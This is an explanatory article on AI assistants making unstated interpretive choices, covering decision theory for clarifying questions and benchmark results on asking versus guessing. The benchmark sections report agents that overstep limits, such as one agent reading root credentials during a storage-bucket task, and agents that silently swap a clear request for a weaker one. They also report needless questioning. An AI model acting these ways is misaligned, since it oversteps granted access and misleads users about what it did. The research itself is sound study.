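# Silent interpretive assumptions by AI assistants and their cumulative influence on users

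## What a silent interpretive assumption is

People rarely tell an AI assistant everything that the right answer to their request depends on. The assistant has to settle the rest, and it often does so without telling the user that anything was left open. A silent interpretive assumption, or silent assumption for short, is a choice the assistant makes, without mentioning it, between readings that the request left open, when that choice shapes the answer.

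Take a manager at a wholesale company who types "list our top customers" into an assistant that can read the sales records. Suppose the three largest accounts look like this (the names and figures are invented):

| Customer | Revenue | Orders | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $900,000 | 12 | $30,000 |
| Birch | $600,000 | 340 | $80,000 |
| Cedar | $400,000 | 95 | $110,000 |

The assistant ranks by revenue and returns Alder, Birch, Cedar. It does not say that ranking by number of orders would put Birch first, or that ranking by profit would reverse the list. The list is fine if the manager wants to know which accounts bring in the most money. But if she is deciding whom to reward with a discount, it puts the least profitable of the three first, and nothing on the screen gives her a reason to check it.

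Her request was not careless. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, point out that a request specifying everything would be useless, since a complete description of an image would have to be as large as the image. Good requests state the essentials and leave the rest implicit, and problems arise when someone leaves out a detail that matters. In their example, a picture of a family having breakfast, the wood of the table hardly matters unless the picture is an advertisement for a furniture catalogue. Sometimes the user could not have supplied the detail, because they lacked the technical vocabulary or a clear idea of what they wanted.

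### The three-part test

The most usable definition comes from programming. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, a tool that lists such choices beside the code a model writes, calls something an implicit assumption when it meets three conditions:

1. The request does not state it.
2. The output behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the request and would produce a meaningfully different output.

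For code, "meaningfully different" means that the program behaves differently on at least one input that the request allows. Wu applies this definition to a common interview exercise, finding two numbers in a list that add up to a target. GPT-4o's seven-line solution contains four assumptions. It returns the positions of the numbers instead of the numbers themselves, stops at the first pair it finds, returns an empty list when no pair exists, and uses extra memory to save time. The last is doubtful because a slower method gives the same answer on a list with exactly one valid pair. It meets the definition only if speed and memory count as behaviour, as Wu evidently thinks they do.

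An ordinary answer can't be run on inputs, so it needs a different test for a meaningful difference. One workable test is whether a person who reasonably meant something else would have needed an answer different enough to change what they believe or do. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives everyday questions that easily pass this test. "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films, and the 2018 start date of *MasterChef Junior* depends on whether the viewer is in the United States or Britain. The other meaning has to be reasonable, and nobody who asks for top customers wants them ranked by height, so ignoring that reading is not a meaningful assumption. Ranking them by revenue instead of profit is one, because the user could reasonably have meant either. People will sometimes disagree about which other readings are reasonable.

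The assumption must also be silent, which is a separate condition from the test. An assistant that writes "ranked by revenue; by profit the order reverses" has made the same choice as before, but it has stated the assumption, so the manager can correct it.

Requiring that the request leave the matter open also excludes some failures that look very similar to the user. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes models searching for cars through a company's programming interface, whose documentation listed only "used or new" as vehicle conditions. Asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for "used" in all 23 cases and got back 21 plausible but wrong listings. The request was clear, so there was no need to ask what the user meant. The models failed to follow instructions by replacing the request with a weaker one.

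### Ambiguous wording and missing information

A request can leave a matter open in two ways. An ambiguous request has wording that allows two or more readings with different answers, as with "Who played Annie?" An underspecified request leaves out information on which the right answer depends. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a method for testing AI agents (assistants that carry out long tasks by themselves) on deliberately incomplete instructions, draw the line by what the assistant can deliver. Each reading of an ambiguous request leads to an answer that is complete in its own terms, while a request with critical information missing cannot succeed until someone supplies it. They sort the missing information into four kinds:

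- **Goal**: what to produce, or what counts as finished. "Write the summary" does not say for whom or how long.
- **Constraint**: the thresholds, filters or rules to apply. "List top customers" is their own example, because nothing defines "top".
- **Input**: which data, file or system to use. "Run analysis on the customer table" does not say which database.
- **Context**: background that people inside an organisation take for granted. "Send the report to the team" does not say which team, or whether to use email or chat.

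The manager's four-word request has every kind of gap. She has not said what the list is for, which measure or period to use, which sales system to read, or whether "our" means her region or the whole company. Her request also shows that ambiguity and missing information are hard to separate in practice. The assistant faces the same problem whether we describe "top" as having several readings or the ranking measure as missing.

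Silent assumptions depend more on whether the gap stops the work. An assistant that cannot find any customer table has to say so, but if it finds two, it may open one without mentioning the other. A missing ranking measure never stops the work, because the assistant can always fall back on revenue. For this reason, vague wording can be worse than a missing detail. Pu and colleagues report that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong guesses, whereas deleting the detail altogether might have let them notice the gap.

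Many gaps in a request are harmless. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from questions for deep research agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations. One question asked how the drug methotrexate works in moderate-to-severe atopic dermatitis. When they removed the severity, the agent still covered everything the full question called for, and its score did not change.

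### Three ways to respond

When a request leaves something important unspecified, an assistant can ask a clarifying question, state its assumption and proceed, or proceed silently. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) illustrates all three with a traveller who asks how long it takes to get from Venice to Paris, meaning the drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas. An assistant that proceeds silently gives her the flight time between the Italian and French cities. Another asks which cities she means and how she is travelling. A third answers and states its assumptions, so that she can see what to add to her question.

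Asking a question interrupts the user and delays the work, and Pu and colleagues note that too many questions erode trust. Stating an assumption adds only a line to read, but it helps only if the user reads that line and knows enough to object. Proceeding silently requires nothing from the user at the time, and when the guess is right, the user is better off than with either alternative. It therefore makes no sense to want an assistant that asks about everything.

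Wen and colleagues sort agents' behaviour into nearly the same three classes, which they name Ask, Assume and Unaware. The name "Unaware" is slightly too strong, because a model can fail to mention an ambiguity that it is able to detect. Su and Cardie found that models often recognised a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but still answered it directly. Wen and colleagues also read the agents' working notes as well as their final reports, so an assumption that appears only in the notes could be classed as Assume even though it is silent to a user who sees only the report.

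OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgement where instructions do not address the situation. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model facing an ambiguous question should cover the possible readings if it can and seek clarification as needed. The revised spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", although that passage is more about paternalism than ranking measures.

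Under the same document, as Mowshowitz summarises it, the model should use what it knows of a user's history and work the information in silently or naturally where possible. That is harmless when the history makes clear what the user wants. If the manager has asked for profit rankings every month for a year, ranking by profit is hardly an assumption. When the history only makes one reading more likely, the assistant is still guessing, and the guidance as summarised gives it some reason not to disclose the guess.

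### True answers to a different question

A user can, in principle, catch a factual error by checking the statement. But the manager could check every revenue figure against the ledger, find them all correct, and still not discover the assumption behind them. In programming, Wu uses the term "working-but-wrong" for code that passes its tests but violates what the developer meant. For example, a login system that protects passwords with MD5, an outdated scrambling method, will still pass every functional test of whether it admits the right people and keeps others out.

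Wen and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of the difference between a true answer and a useful one. They scored each report on how well it covered what the full question called for and how often the documents it cited supported its claims. For the two agents that cite sources, removing all the key details from questions cut coverage by 26 to 45 per cent on the two benchmarks where both scores were available. The share of citations that supported their claims, which started at about half for one agent and 70 per cent for the other, showed no statistically significant change. Some loss of coverage was inevitable, because the scorers judged each report against the full question, which the agent never saw. Users do the same when they judge an answer against details they had in mind but didn't type.

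In one of their medical cases, for example, the full question asked about nebulised tranexamic acid, an inhaled drug that helps blood to clot, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the question omitted the operation, the agent wrote mainly about patients coughing up blood from the lungs, and its coverage score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A worried parent, unlike a surgeon, might not notice the mismatch. Wen and colleagues name medicine as a field where readers could draw conclusions that do not apply to them.

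Silent assumptions also differ from flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy. A flattering assistant adjusts its answer to fit what the user seems to believe or want to hear, but an assistant can make a silent assumption without knowing the user's opinions. The manager expressed no preference for revenue; the ranking came from the model's default reading, the interpretation it picks most often when a request is ambiguous. Flattery therefore tends to confirm users' existing views, whereas default readings can lead users with quite different purposes towards the same conclusions.

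An earlier Model Spec, whose list of rules Mowshowitz reproduces in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, had separate entries for not lying, not being sycophantic, and stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate. The entry on assumptions ranked below the other two, as a guideline, which context can override implicitly. But OpenAI's guidance recognises elsewhere that true statements can mislead. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) considers a user who asks for the distance to the sun in miles when the company running the assistant has told it to use only metric units. Giving the correct figure in kilometres without mentioning the conflict counts as misleading the user.

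### Anchoring and automation bias

Two findings about people, both much older than AI assistants, suggest why a user might not recover from a silent choice.

Anchoring is the influence of a first number, draft or framing on later judgement. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made it famous in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of their subjects. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who had seen 10, and 45 among those who had seen 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number they are shown and adjust too little. A revenue ranking is a far more sensible starting point than a number from a wheel, so people may find it harder to adjust away from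 it.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s in research on automated cockpits. They distinguished errors of commission, following a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In one of their experiments, students did a simulated flight task with an aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to flag an event, they missed it more often than students who had no aid. Silent assumptions encourage errors of omission in particular, because an answer with no caveat looks the same whether the request had one reading or several.

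### From one choice to a lasting effect

A silent assumption changes what someone thinks only if the model picks a reading that differs from what the user meant, the user does not notice, and the user then believes the answer or acts on it. The effect grows only if this happens repeatedly. In the manager's case, the assistant ranks customers by revenue, she takes the list to be simply the top customers, Alder gets the discount, and next quarter she asks the same question in the same words.

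Any of these links can fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant misreads 30 per cent of her requests, that she overlooks 80 per cent of those misreadings, and that she acts on half of the ones she overlooks. Then 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 12 per cent, of her requests end in a misdirected decision. Halving any one of the three rates halves the result. A high rate of silent guessing is therefore weak evidence of harm by itself. Su and Cardie plausibly warn that hidden assumptions can carry errors into later decisions, but their experiments measure how models handle questions and don't measure the decisions people then make.

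When an assistant uses the same default reading every time, its mistakes are all in the same direction and the user is less likely to notice them. If it ranked the manager's customers by revenue one month and by profit the next, its mistakes would partly cancel, and she would soon wonder why her lists disagreed. With revenue as the constant default, she has no such clue, and over enough requests she might stop thinking of profit as a way to rank customers at all. This would be an example of interpretive drift, the movement of a user's questions, beliefs or decisions towards the assistant's default readings over many interactions.

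## Theory: when a question is worth its cost

The manager's assistant could have asked which ranking she wanted. Asking would have prevented a mistake if she meant something other than revenue, but wasted her time if she meant revenue. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, gives a way to weigh these possibilities. It defines the value of information as how much the expected outcome improves if the assistant learns a fact before acting. A clarifying question is worth asking when that improvement outweighs the user's time and patience it takes up.

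### The value of a question

Pranav M R and colleagues, who train an image-generation assistant on this principle, write the value of a question as the difference between two expected outcomes. In simplified notation:

V = Σ P(a) × B(a) − B₀

- **P(a)** is the probability that the user gives answer a, and Σ adds up the results for every possible answer.
- **B(a)** is the expected value to the user of the best response the assistant can give after hearing a.
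- **B₀** is the expected value of the best response it can give now, without asking.

A question has no value if every answer would lead to the same response. In an example from *AskWise* (2026), a method for querying databases, a user asks for total revenue. Three completed orders add up to $100, and a pending order has no amount recorded. If the user wants completed orders only, the total is $100 whatever the missing amount is, so asking about it is pointless. Likewise, if the manager's customers ranked the same by revenue as by number of orders, her request would be just as ambiguous, but the assistant would have no reason to ask which she meant.

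Leaving aside the burden of asking, a question can't have negative value if it changes only what the assistant knows, because the assistant can always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The proof requires that the assistant's possible responses and their value to the user stay the same, which isn't always true of real questions.

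The classic statement of the idea is Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Howard objected that information theory measured how uncertain someone was without considering what they might lose because of it. As an example, he calculated what a company bidding for a contract should pay to learn its own costs or its rival's bid in advance.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), applied the same reasoning to software that infers what users want. LookOut, a Microsoft program, read a user's email and estimated the probability p that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar. The expected value of opening the calendar is p times its value when the user wants it, plus (1 − p) times its value when they don't. Asking is less useful than opening a calendar the user wants, but less annoying than opening one they don't.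 LookOut therefore did nothing when p was below a lower threshold, opened the calendar when p was above a higher one, and asked in between. A chat assistant has a harder problem, because it has already received a request and has to produce something.

*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) uses the idea to rank questions to ask people seeking technical help on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For someone struggling to configure the Ubuntu operating system, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" should rank above a question about their wifi card. The ranking formula has no B₀, since subtracting the same number from every score would not change the order of the questions. It therefore can't determine whether even the best question is worth asking.

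### Silence, a stated assumption and a question compared

Suppose the manager means revenue with probability 0.7 and number of orders with probability 0.3. A right list is worth 10 points to her. A wrong list that she doesn't notice is worth −5, because it misdirects the discount, and a wrong list that she notices and has corrected is worth 7. She catches 20 per cent of silent errors, but 80 per cent if the answer includes the words "ranked by revenue". All these figures are invented. The three responses then have these expected values:

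- **Proceeding silently:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × −5) = 6.22
- **Stating the assumption:** 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × −5) = 8.38, minus the cost of reading the note, n
- **Asking:** 10, minus the cost of the question, q

If silence is the only alternative, the question is worth 10 − 6.22 = 3.78 points. If the assistant can also state its assumption, B₀ rises to 8.38 − n and the question is worth only 1.62 + n. A cheap note therefore removes more than half of the reason to ask. Comparing the three values in pairs shows when each is best:

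- Ask when q is below both 3.78 and 1.62 + n.
- State the assumption when n is below 2.16 and q is above 1.62 + n.
- Proceed silently when n is above 2.16 and q is above 3.78.

If one point equals one minute of the manager's time, a note that takes six seconds to read counts as 0.1 points, so asking is best if the question takes her less than about 1 minute 43 seconds. She can type "orders" much faster than that if she is at her desk. If she has gone to lunch and needs the list when she returns, the assistant should state its assumption and carry on. Saying nothing is best only if a short note would lose her more than two minutes, which might happen if the list feeds straight into software that can't handle an extra line of text.

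The figure of 10 for asking is a low estimate, because it assumes that the manager understands the question and that the assistant then gets the list right. *CATWAY* (2026), a method for deciding when a robot should ask about an instruction, normally treats the cost of asking as fixed, but one variant adds the expected cost of mistakes after the reply.

### How the best choice changes

Let p be the probability of the reading the assistant picks, and c the share of wrong readings that the user catches. With the manager's payoffs, a wrong reading is worth 7c − 5(1 − c) points on average, which is 15 − 12c less than a right one. The expected loss from not asking is therefore (1 − p) × (15 − 12c). The table changes one feature of the example at a time, and only its last column includes the points lost to the note and the question.

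| Case | Silence | Stating | With a free note, ask if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6.22 | 8.38 | 1.62 |
| An unnoticed error is worth −50 | −4.58 | 5.68 | 4.32 |
| She means revenue with probability 0.95 | 9.37 | 9.73 | 0.27 |
| The two readings are equally likely | 3.70 | 7.30 | 2.70 |
| An expert catches 80% of silent errors, 90% with a note | 8.38 | 8.74 | 1.26 |
| A new employee catches none, 20% with a note | 5.50 | 6.22 | 3.78 |

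When a wrong assumption would do more harm, an assistant has more reason to ask, even if the question is a burden to the user. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a version of Twenty Questions in which identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both games. In the medical game, the paper's agent kept asking for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence would have stopped. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), similarly suggests stating an assumption instead of asking a trivial question, but warns about mistakes that are hard to undo, such as a mistaken payment.

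When one reading is dominant, the three responses are worth almost the same, and even a quick question may cost more than it gains.

The user's ability to spot errors matters just as much. The new employee may not know that another ranking would suit the purpose better, so the note helps them little. People who know least about a subject therefore have the most to gain from a question.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include users' corrections in their calculation, and their method asks fewer questions when users can correct an answer afterwards. In the main version of that test, a language model plays the user, with access to the full request, and corrects any answer that doesn't match it. If the manager were that attentive, a silent guess would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1, so asking would be worthwhile only if a question cost less than 0.9. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that the method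 also copes with an inattentive simulated user, but they have not yet tested it with real people.

### What a question costs

An interruption is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else. Horvitz's LookOut accounted for this by learning how long people liked to spend reading a message before being offered help. The delay can do more harm than the interruption. A question in a live chat holds up the work for a few seconds, but an agent that stops overnight to ask which database to use sits idle until morning.

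These burdens add up because a long task contains so many choices. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people liked clarifying questions while an agent was browsing the web for them, but predicts that a question about every decision, such as whether to trust a source, would be too much. Assistants are also poor at telling which details a request leaves open. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026), a language agent turned engineers' written briefs into settings for software that designs the shape of parts. When the agent was allowed to ask questions, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that already contained everything it needed. Restricting its questions to details it had marked as assumptions stopped the needless ones, but it then got three fewer results right because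 it didn't ask about some of the details it had marked.

Dong and colleagues warn that too many questions also erode trust, but their calculation gives every question the same penalty, even though a fifth question in a row is surely more irritating than the first. A few good questions seem not to erode trust. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. The half who answered two carefully chosen questions before each recommendation were more satisfied than the others, and their general trust in the assistant was no different.

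The same experiment revealed a less obvious drawback of asking questions. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52 per cent of the recommendations that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39 per cent. Part of that gap may be harmless, because their recommendations also matched the preferences they had just given, leaving them fewer reasons to want changes. They pointed out 30 per cent of errors, compared with 38 per cent for the others, but this difference was not statistically significant. More worryingly, the people who answered questions pointed out 23 per cent of errors in the parts of the recommendation that a question had touched on, compared with 37 per cent in the part that no question had covered.

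So a question can change how carefully the user checks the answer, which violates the condition in Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' proof. The manager's example gives a rough estimate of the effect. If one list in ten contains an unrelated error, and she misses an extra 13 per cent of them after answering a question, the loss is 0.1 × 0.13 × 12, or about 0.16 points. That is small compared with the 1.62 points she gains from the question over a free note. If half of the lists contained an error, the loss would be 0.78 points.

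### Uncertainty about intent and uncertainty about facts

To use the formula, an assistant needs to estimate its uncertainty about what the user means. Its overall uncertainty is a poor guide, because it can be high even when the question is clear. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) separates uncertainty about the user's intent from uncertainty about the answer. "Who won the US Open?" is ambiguous because the user could mean the men's or the women's singles, and a clarifying question can settle that. But if the model lacks the information about who won the women's singles, asking the user won't help. Asking is most useful when the intent is unclear and the model could answer correctly once it was clarified.

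An ambiguous sentence doesn't always call for a question either. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but rarely does. Zhang and Choi therefore try to estimate how likely each reading is, using a method called Intent-Sim:

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
2. It plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
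4. The share of answers in each group serves as the probability of that reading, and the entropy of these shares measures the uncertainty.

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, which is zero when all the answers agree and one bit when they split evenly between two readings. When someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80 per cent of the simulated users mean awards won and 20 per cent mean nominations, which gives 0.72 bits. The manager's 70–30 split gives 0.88 bits.

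Zhang and Choi tested the method on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. It narrowly beat three other methods in four of six combinations of task and model. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.50 and 0.63 at identifying the cases that a question would improve. The models were GPT-3 and two versions of Llama 2, all now very old.

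Their results also illustrate why the distinction matters. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on questions from 52 to 62 per cent, so more than a third of its answers were still wrong after it had been told what the user meant. The model's first guess at the intent was often already right, and the gain rose from 10 points to 18 when they gave every reading equal weight, including the rare ones.

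Entropy doesn't measure how much an error matters, so the manager's request has an entropy of 0.88 bits whether an unnoticed error would lose her 5 points or 50. Zhang and Choi leave the judgement of how much errors matter to whoever decides how often the assistant may ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their method with a version that chose questions by how much they reduced uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, when the first answer was final, that version was nearly as accurate but asked up to 2.8 times as many questions.

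### What the formula takes for granted

The assistant has to estimate the probabilities, and a model with a strong default reading may miss the ambiguity. Suppose it gives the order-count reading a probability of 5 per cent when the true figure is 30. Ten independent simulated answers would then all miss that reading 60 per cent of the time. Even if the assistant considers it, it will estimate that asking gains 0.63 points over staying silent, when the true gain is 3.78, and so won't ask if the penalty for a question is one point. Dong and colleagues found that models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for medical diagnosis, where mistakes matter more. Their method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but in one test with a very high penalty for questions, it asked too many and did worse than never asking.

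Such errors matter less when the assistant states its assumption. If a note subtracts 0.1 points, it still leaves the manager better off whenever the other reading has a probability above about 1.4 per cent. But an assistant that followed this rule everywhere would fill its answers with notes, and she would soon stop reading them, which would lower the 80 per cent catch rate that justified them.

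The assistant also needs to know what each outcome is worth to the user. LookOut let people set these values themselves. Here, the stakes depend on what the list is for, which the manager never said, so the assistant lacks a fact it needs to decide whether to ask. Finding out may take two questions. Learning that the list is for discounts might not change the ranking by itself, but it would prompt the assistant to ask whether the discounts should reward sales or profit. A calculation limited to one question ahead, like that of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, would give the first question no value.

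The user may also not have a settled preference to report. *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool, draws on the psychologist Paul Slovic's argument that people often construct preferences from the options in front of them. A writer who wouldn't think to ask for a warmer message may realise they want one when they see the option. In tests of *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), which place questions and alternatives inside AI-generated screens, most of the preferences people expressed came in response to those prompts. A question can help someone discover what they want, but so can a first draft, and people may answer a question better after seeing a draft.

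A question can also push the user towards an answer. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compare two paths and only the question changes. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" invite different standards of judgement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) provides slight evidence of a wording effect. In that study, 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair had the same meaning but different wording, yet the average ratings differed by 17.7 points out of 100. Only one of the two differences was statistically significant, and two pairs are far too few to generalise from.

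The options in a question matter as well as its wording. If the assistant asked "By revenue or by number of orders?", the manager would probably pick one, and her answer would settle the matter in the calculation. But the question leaves out profit, which reverses her list.

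## Benchmarks of default behaviour: how often models ask, and how often they guess

By the calculation above, the manager's assistant should ask which ranking she wants whenever answering would take her only a few seconds. Models seldom ask when they haven't been told to. In May 2026, Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of real Google searches. Annotators had found more than one reading in 575 of the questions, with an average of 4.3 readings each. Seven of the ten models answered more than 95 per cent of the ambiguous questions, and none asked for clarification on more than 5 per cent.

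### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

Su and Cardie separately tested whether the models noticed the ambiguity. They gave the models a definition of it and asked them to judge whether each question was ambiguous, instead of answering it. Eight of the ten models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise the ambiguity but don't show it.

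The verdicts on clear questions make that conclusion look too generous. The table gives the results for six of the models, in per cent.

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous | Calls clear questions ambiguous | Asks about ambiguous questions | Asks about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
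| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o recognised more of the ambiguous questions than any other model, but it also called 62 per cent of the clear ones ambiguous. Qwen2.5-14B called nearly 70 per cent of each kind ambiguous, so it barely distinguished between them. If GPT-4.1 had asked for clarification whenever it classified a question as ambiguous, it would have done so for about half of the clear questions. These models were poor at detecting ambiguity and made almost no use of what they did detect when answering. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification more often than any other model, but slightly more often about clear questions than about ambiguous ones.

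Compared with human annotators, the models also attributed ambiguity too often to two people or things sharing a name, and too rarely to scope, meaning the level or subset that the user has in mind. The answer to "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", for example, could be a continent, a front or a single battle. The manager's "our customers" is ambiguous in the same way.

Retrieved documents made the models even less likely to ask. When Su and Cardie added Wikipedia passages to each question, average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46 to 55 per cent, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking about them halved and GPT-4o stopped asking. GPT-4o also recognised 62 per cent of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, down from 80. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat the passages as evidence that the question has an answer. Assistants that search the web before replying could have the same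 problem.

These figures come from models that were already old in May 2026. The newest OpenAI model tested was GPT-4.1, and the two Claude models were version 3.5 according to the main text, although one appendix table labels them 4.5. The answer rates also overstate how often models chose an interpretation without saying so, because the judge, a smaller model, could classify each response only as an answer, a refusal or a question. It had no separate category for answers that stated an assumption or covered several readings, which Wen and colleagues did count in their study of deep research agents.

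### What newer agents ask about

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as agents that operate a web browser. Some of the 74 tasks involved finding information on live websites, and others involved actions such as booking a stay on a copy of a real site. Another model, GPT-5.6-terra, played 44 invented people, ranging from professionals to retired people with little technical experience. Four of them rewrote each task in their own words, leaving out details such a person might not mention. The agent saw only the rewritten request and could ask up to five questions. For comparison, each agent also attempted the original instruction.

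On average, the agents met 68.9 per cent of the requirements when they had the original instruction and 44.1 per cent when they had a rewritten one. All nine models did worse with the rewritten instructions. Among these, scores were lowest for requests from the older characters (40.2 per cent) and highest for requests from experts (50.4 per cent).

Silent assumptions account for only part of this fall. Li and colleagues traced 1,230 runs that scored below the same model's attempt at the original task:

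- In 60 per cent, the agent acted on what the user had said but got at least one requirement wrong.
- In 17 per cent, it lost points only on requirements that the user had never mentioned.
- In 11 per cent, it stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a review first, and the automatic check counted this as a failure.
- In the remaining 12 per cent, it stopped early of its own accord or ignored something the user had said.

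The true figure could be higher than 17 per cent, because an agent can also misread a requirement that the user did mention. But some of those losses were harmless. One older character asked for a gym nearby, although the original instruction named three businesses. The agent found a different gym, which suited the user but met none of the requirements.

The newest models ask more often than those Su and Cardie tested, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. On the information tasks, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 23.0 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 per cent. The other seven asked in fewer than 5 per cent. But GPT-6 Astra asked almost as often, in 21.1 per cent of runs, when it had the complete original instruction, so its questions had little to do with whether anything was missing.

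Both models asked in about half of their action runs, but many of those questions were requests for approval rather than information. Across all nine models, agents asked in 78 per cent of the action runs where the user wanted to review the result first, and in 16 per cent where the user wanted the agent to go ahead. Of all 609 questions, only 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53 per cent were about something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

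Li and colleagues then required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting. It asked an average of 2.4 questions per run, yet its score on the rewritten requests fell from 43.4 to 42.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. On action tasks with the original instruction, its success rate fell from 58.3 to 47.2 per cent. Five of the 36 tasks went from success to failure, and one went from failure to success.

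The simulated users partly explain this result, which seems to count against asking. In the main experiment, 78 per cent of their replies added details that were not in the task, and 9 per cent contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four characters said 2025 or 2026, but the website held data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original instruction, the agent asked nothing and succeeded. The test shows that forcing a model to ask doesn't make it ask about the right thing, but it provides little evidence about how a real person's answers would have helped.

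### Search agents and the software around the model

An early misreading can do more damage in a long search, because each step depends on the one before. For *When Search Agents Should Ask*, Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built 211 search tasks, mostly in Chinese, with one to three ambiguities in each. Without any hint to ask, eleven models each averaged between 0.07 and 0.84 questions per task, although the average task contained 2.2 ambiguities. The best model got 43 per cent of the final answers right. When Tao and colleagues removed the ambiguities and retested five models, their accuracy rose by 27 to 40 percentage points.

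The models were better at spotting a false statement in a request than an unclear name or an unstated criterion. A false statement clashes with the search results, whereas each reading of an ambiguous request leads to results that look good. The manager's "top customers" leaves the criterion unstated, so nothing in her sales records would alert the assistant to the ambiguity.

Agents that searched and then asked the user got past 93 per cent of the ambiguous steps, compared with 57 per cent for those that guessed after little searching and 52 per cent for those that guessed after searching repeatedly. Tao and colleagues think repeated searching often means the agent has noticed several candidates but doesn't ask the user. That is plausible, but agents may also search more on harder steps. The 93 per cent figure doesn't measure the benefit of asking, because the agents chose when to ask and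 the simulated user had a clue written to settle each ambiguity. Ambig-SWE, a test for coding agents, and Pu and colleagues' LHAW are better suited to measuring that benefit.

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the software that controls what the model sees and runs its tools. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models with each of four harnesses on 48 computer tasks. Each task had a complete version and six versions in which the goal, the context or the restrictions were vague or missing. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

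Agents asked a question in about 14 per cent of the runs with incomplete instructions. With a harness called NullClaw they asked in 26.6 per cent, compared with 8.5 to 10.7 per cent for the other three. The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model, mainly because of NullClaw. A user could therefore get far more questions from the same model in one product than in another.

Agents also asked more often when the goal was missing (32 per cent of runs) than when a restriction was missing (5 per cent). A missing restriction, like the manager's missing ranking measure, doesn't stop an agent from finishing the task. When restrictions were missing, agents finished 77.5 per cent of the tasks, about as many as with complete instructions, but not one of those runs obeyed the restrictions. In one task, creating a storage bucket, all three attempts by one agent read a file of root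 credentials. Reading root credentials is the sort of step that should prompt a question, even if it is hard to blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody gave it.

Huang and colleagues did not reply to the agents' questions. They estimated the benefit of a reply by substituting the results the same agent achieved when given complete instructions. The substitution raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing but by only 3 when a restriction was missing, largely because agents rarely asked about restrictions.

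### Assumptions in longer conversations

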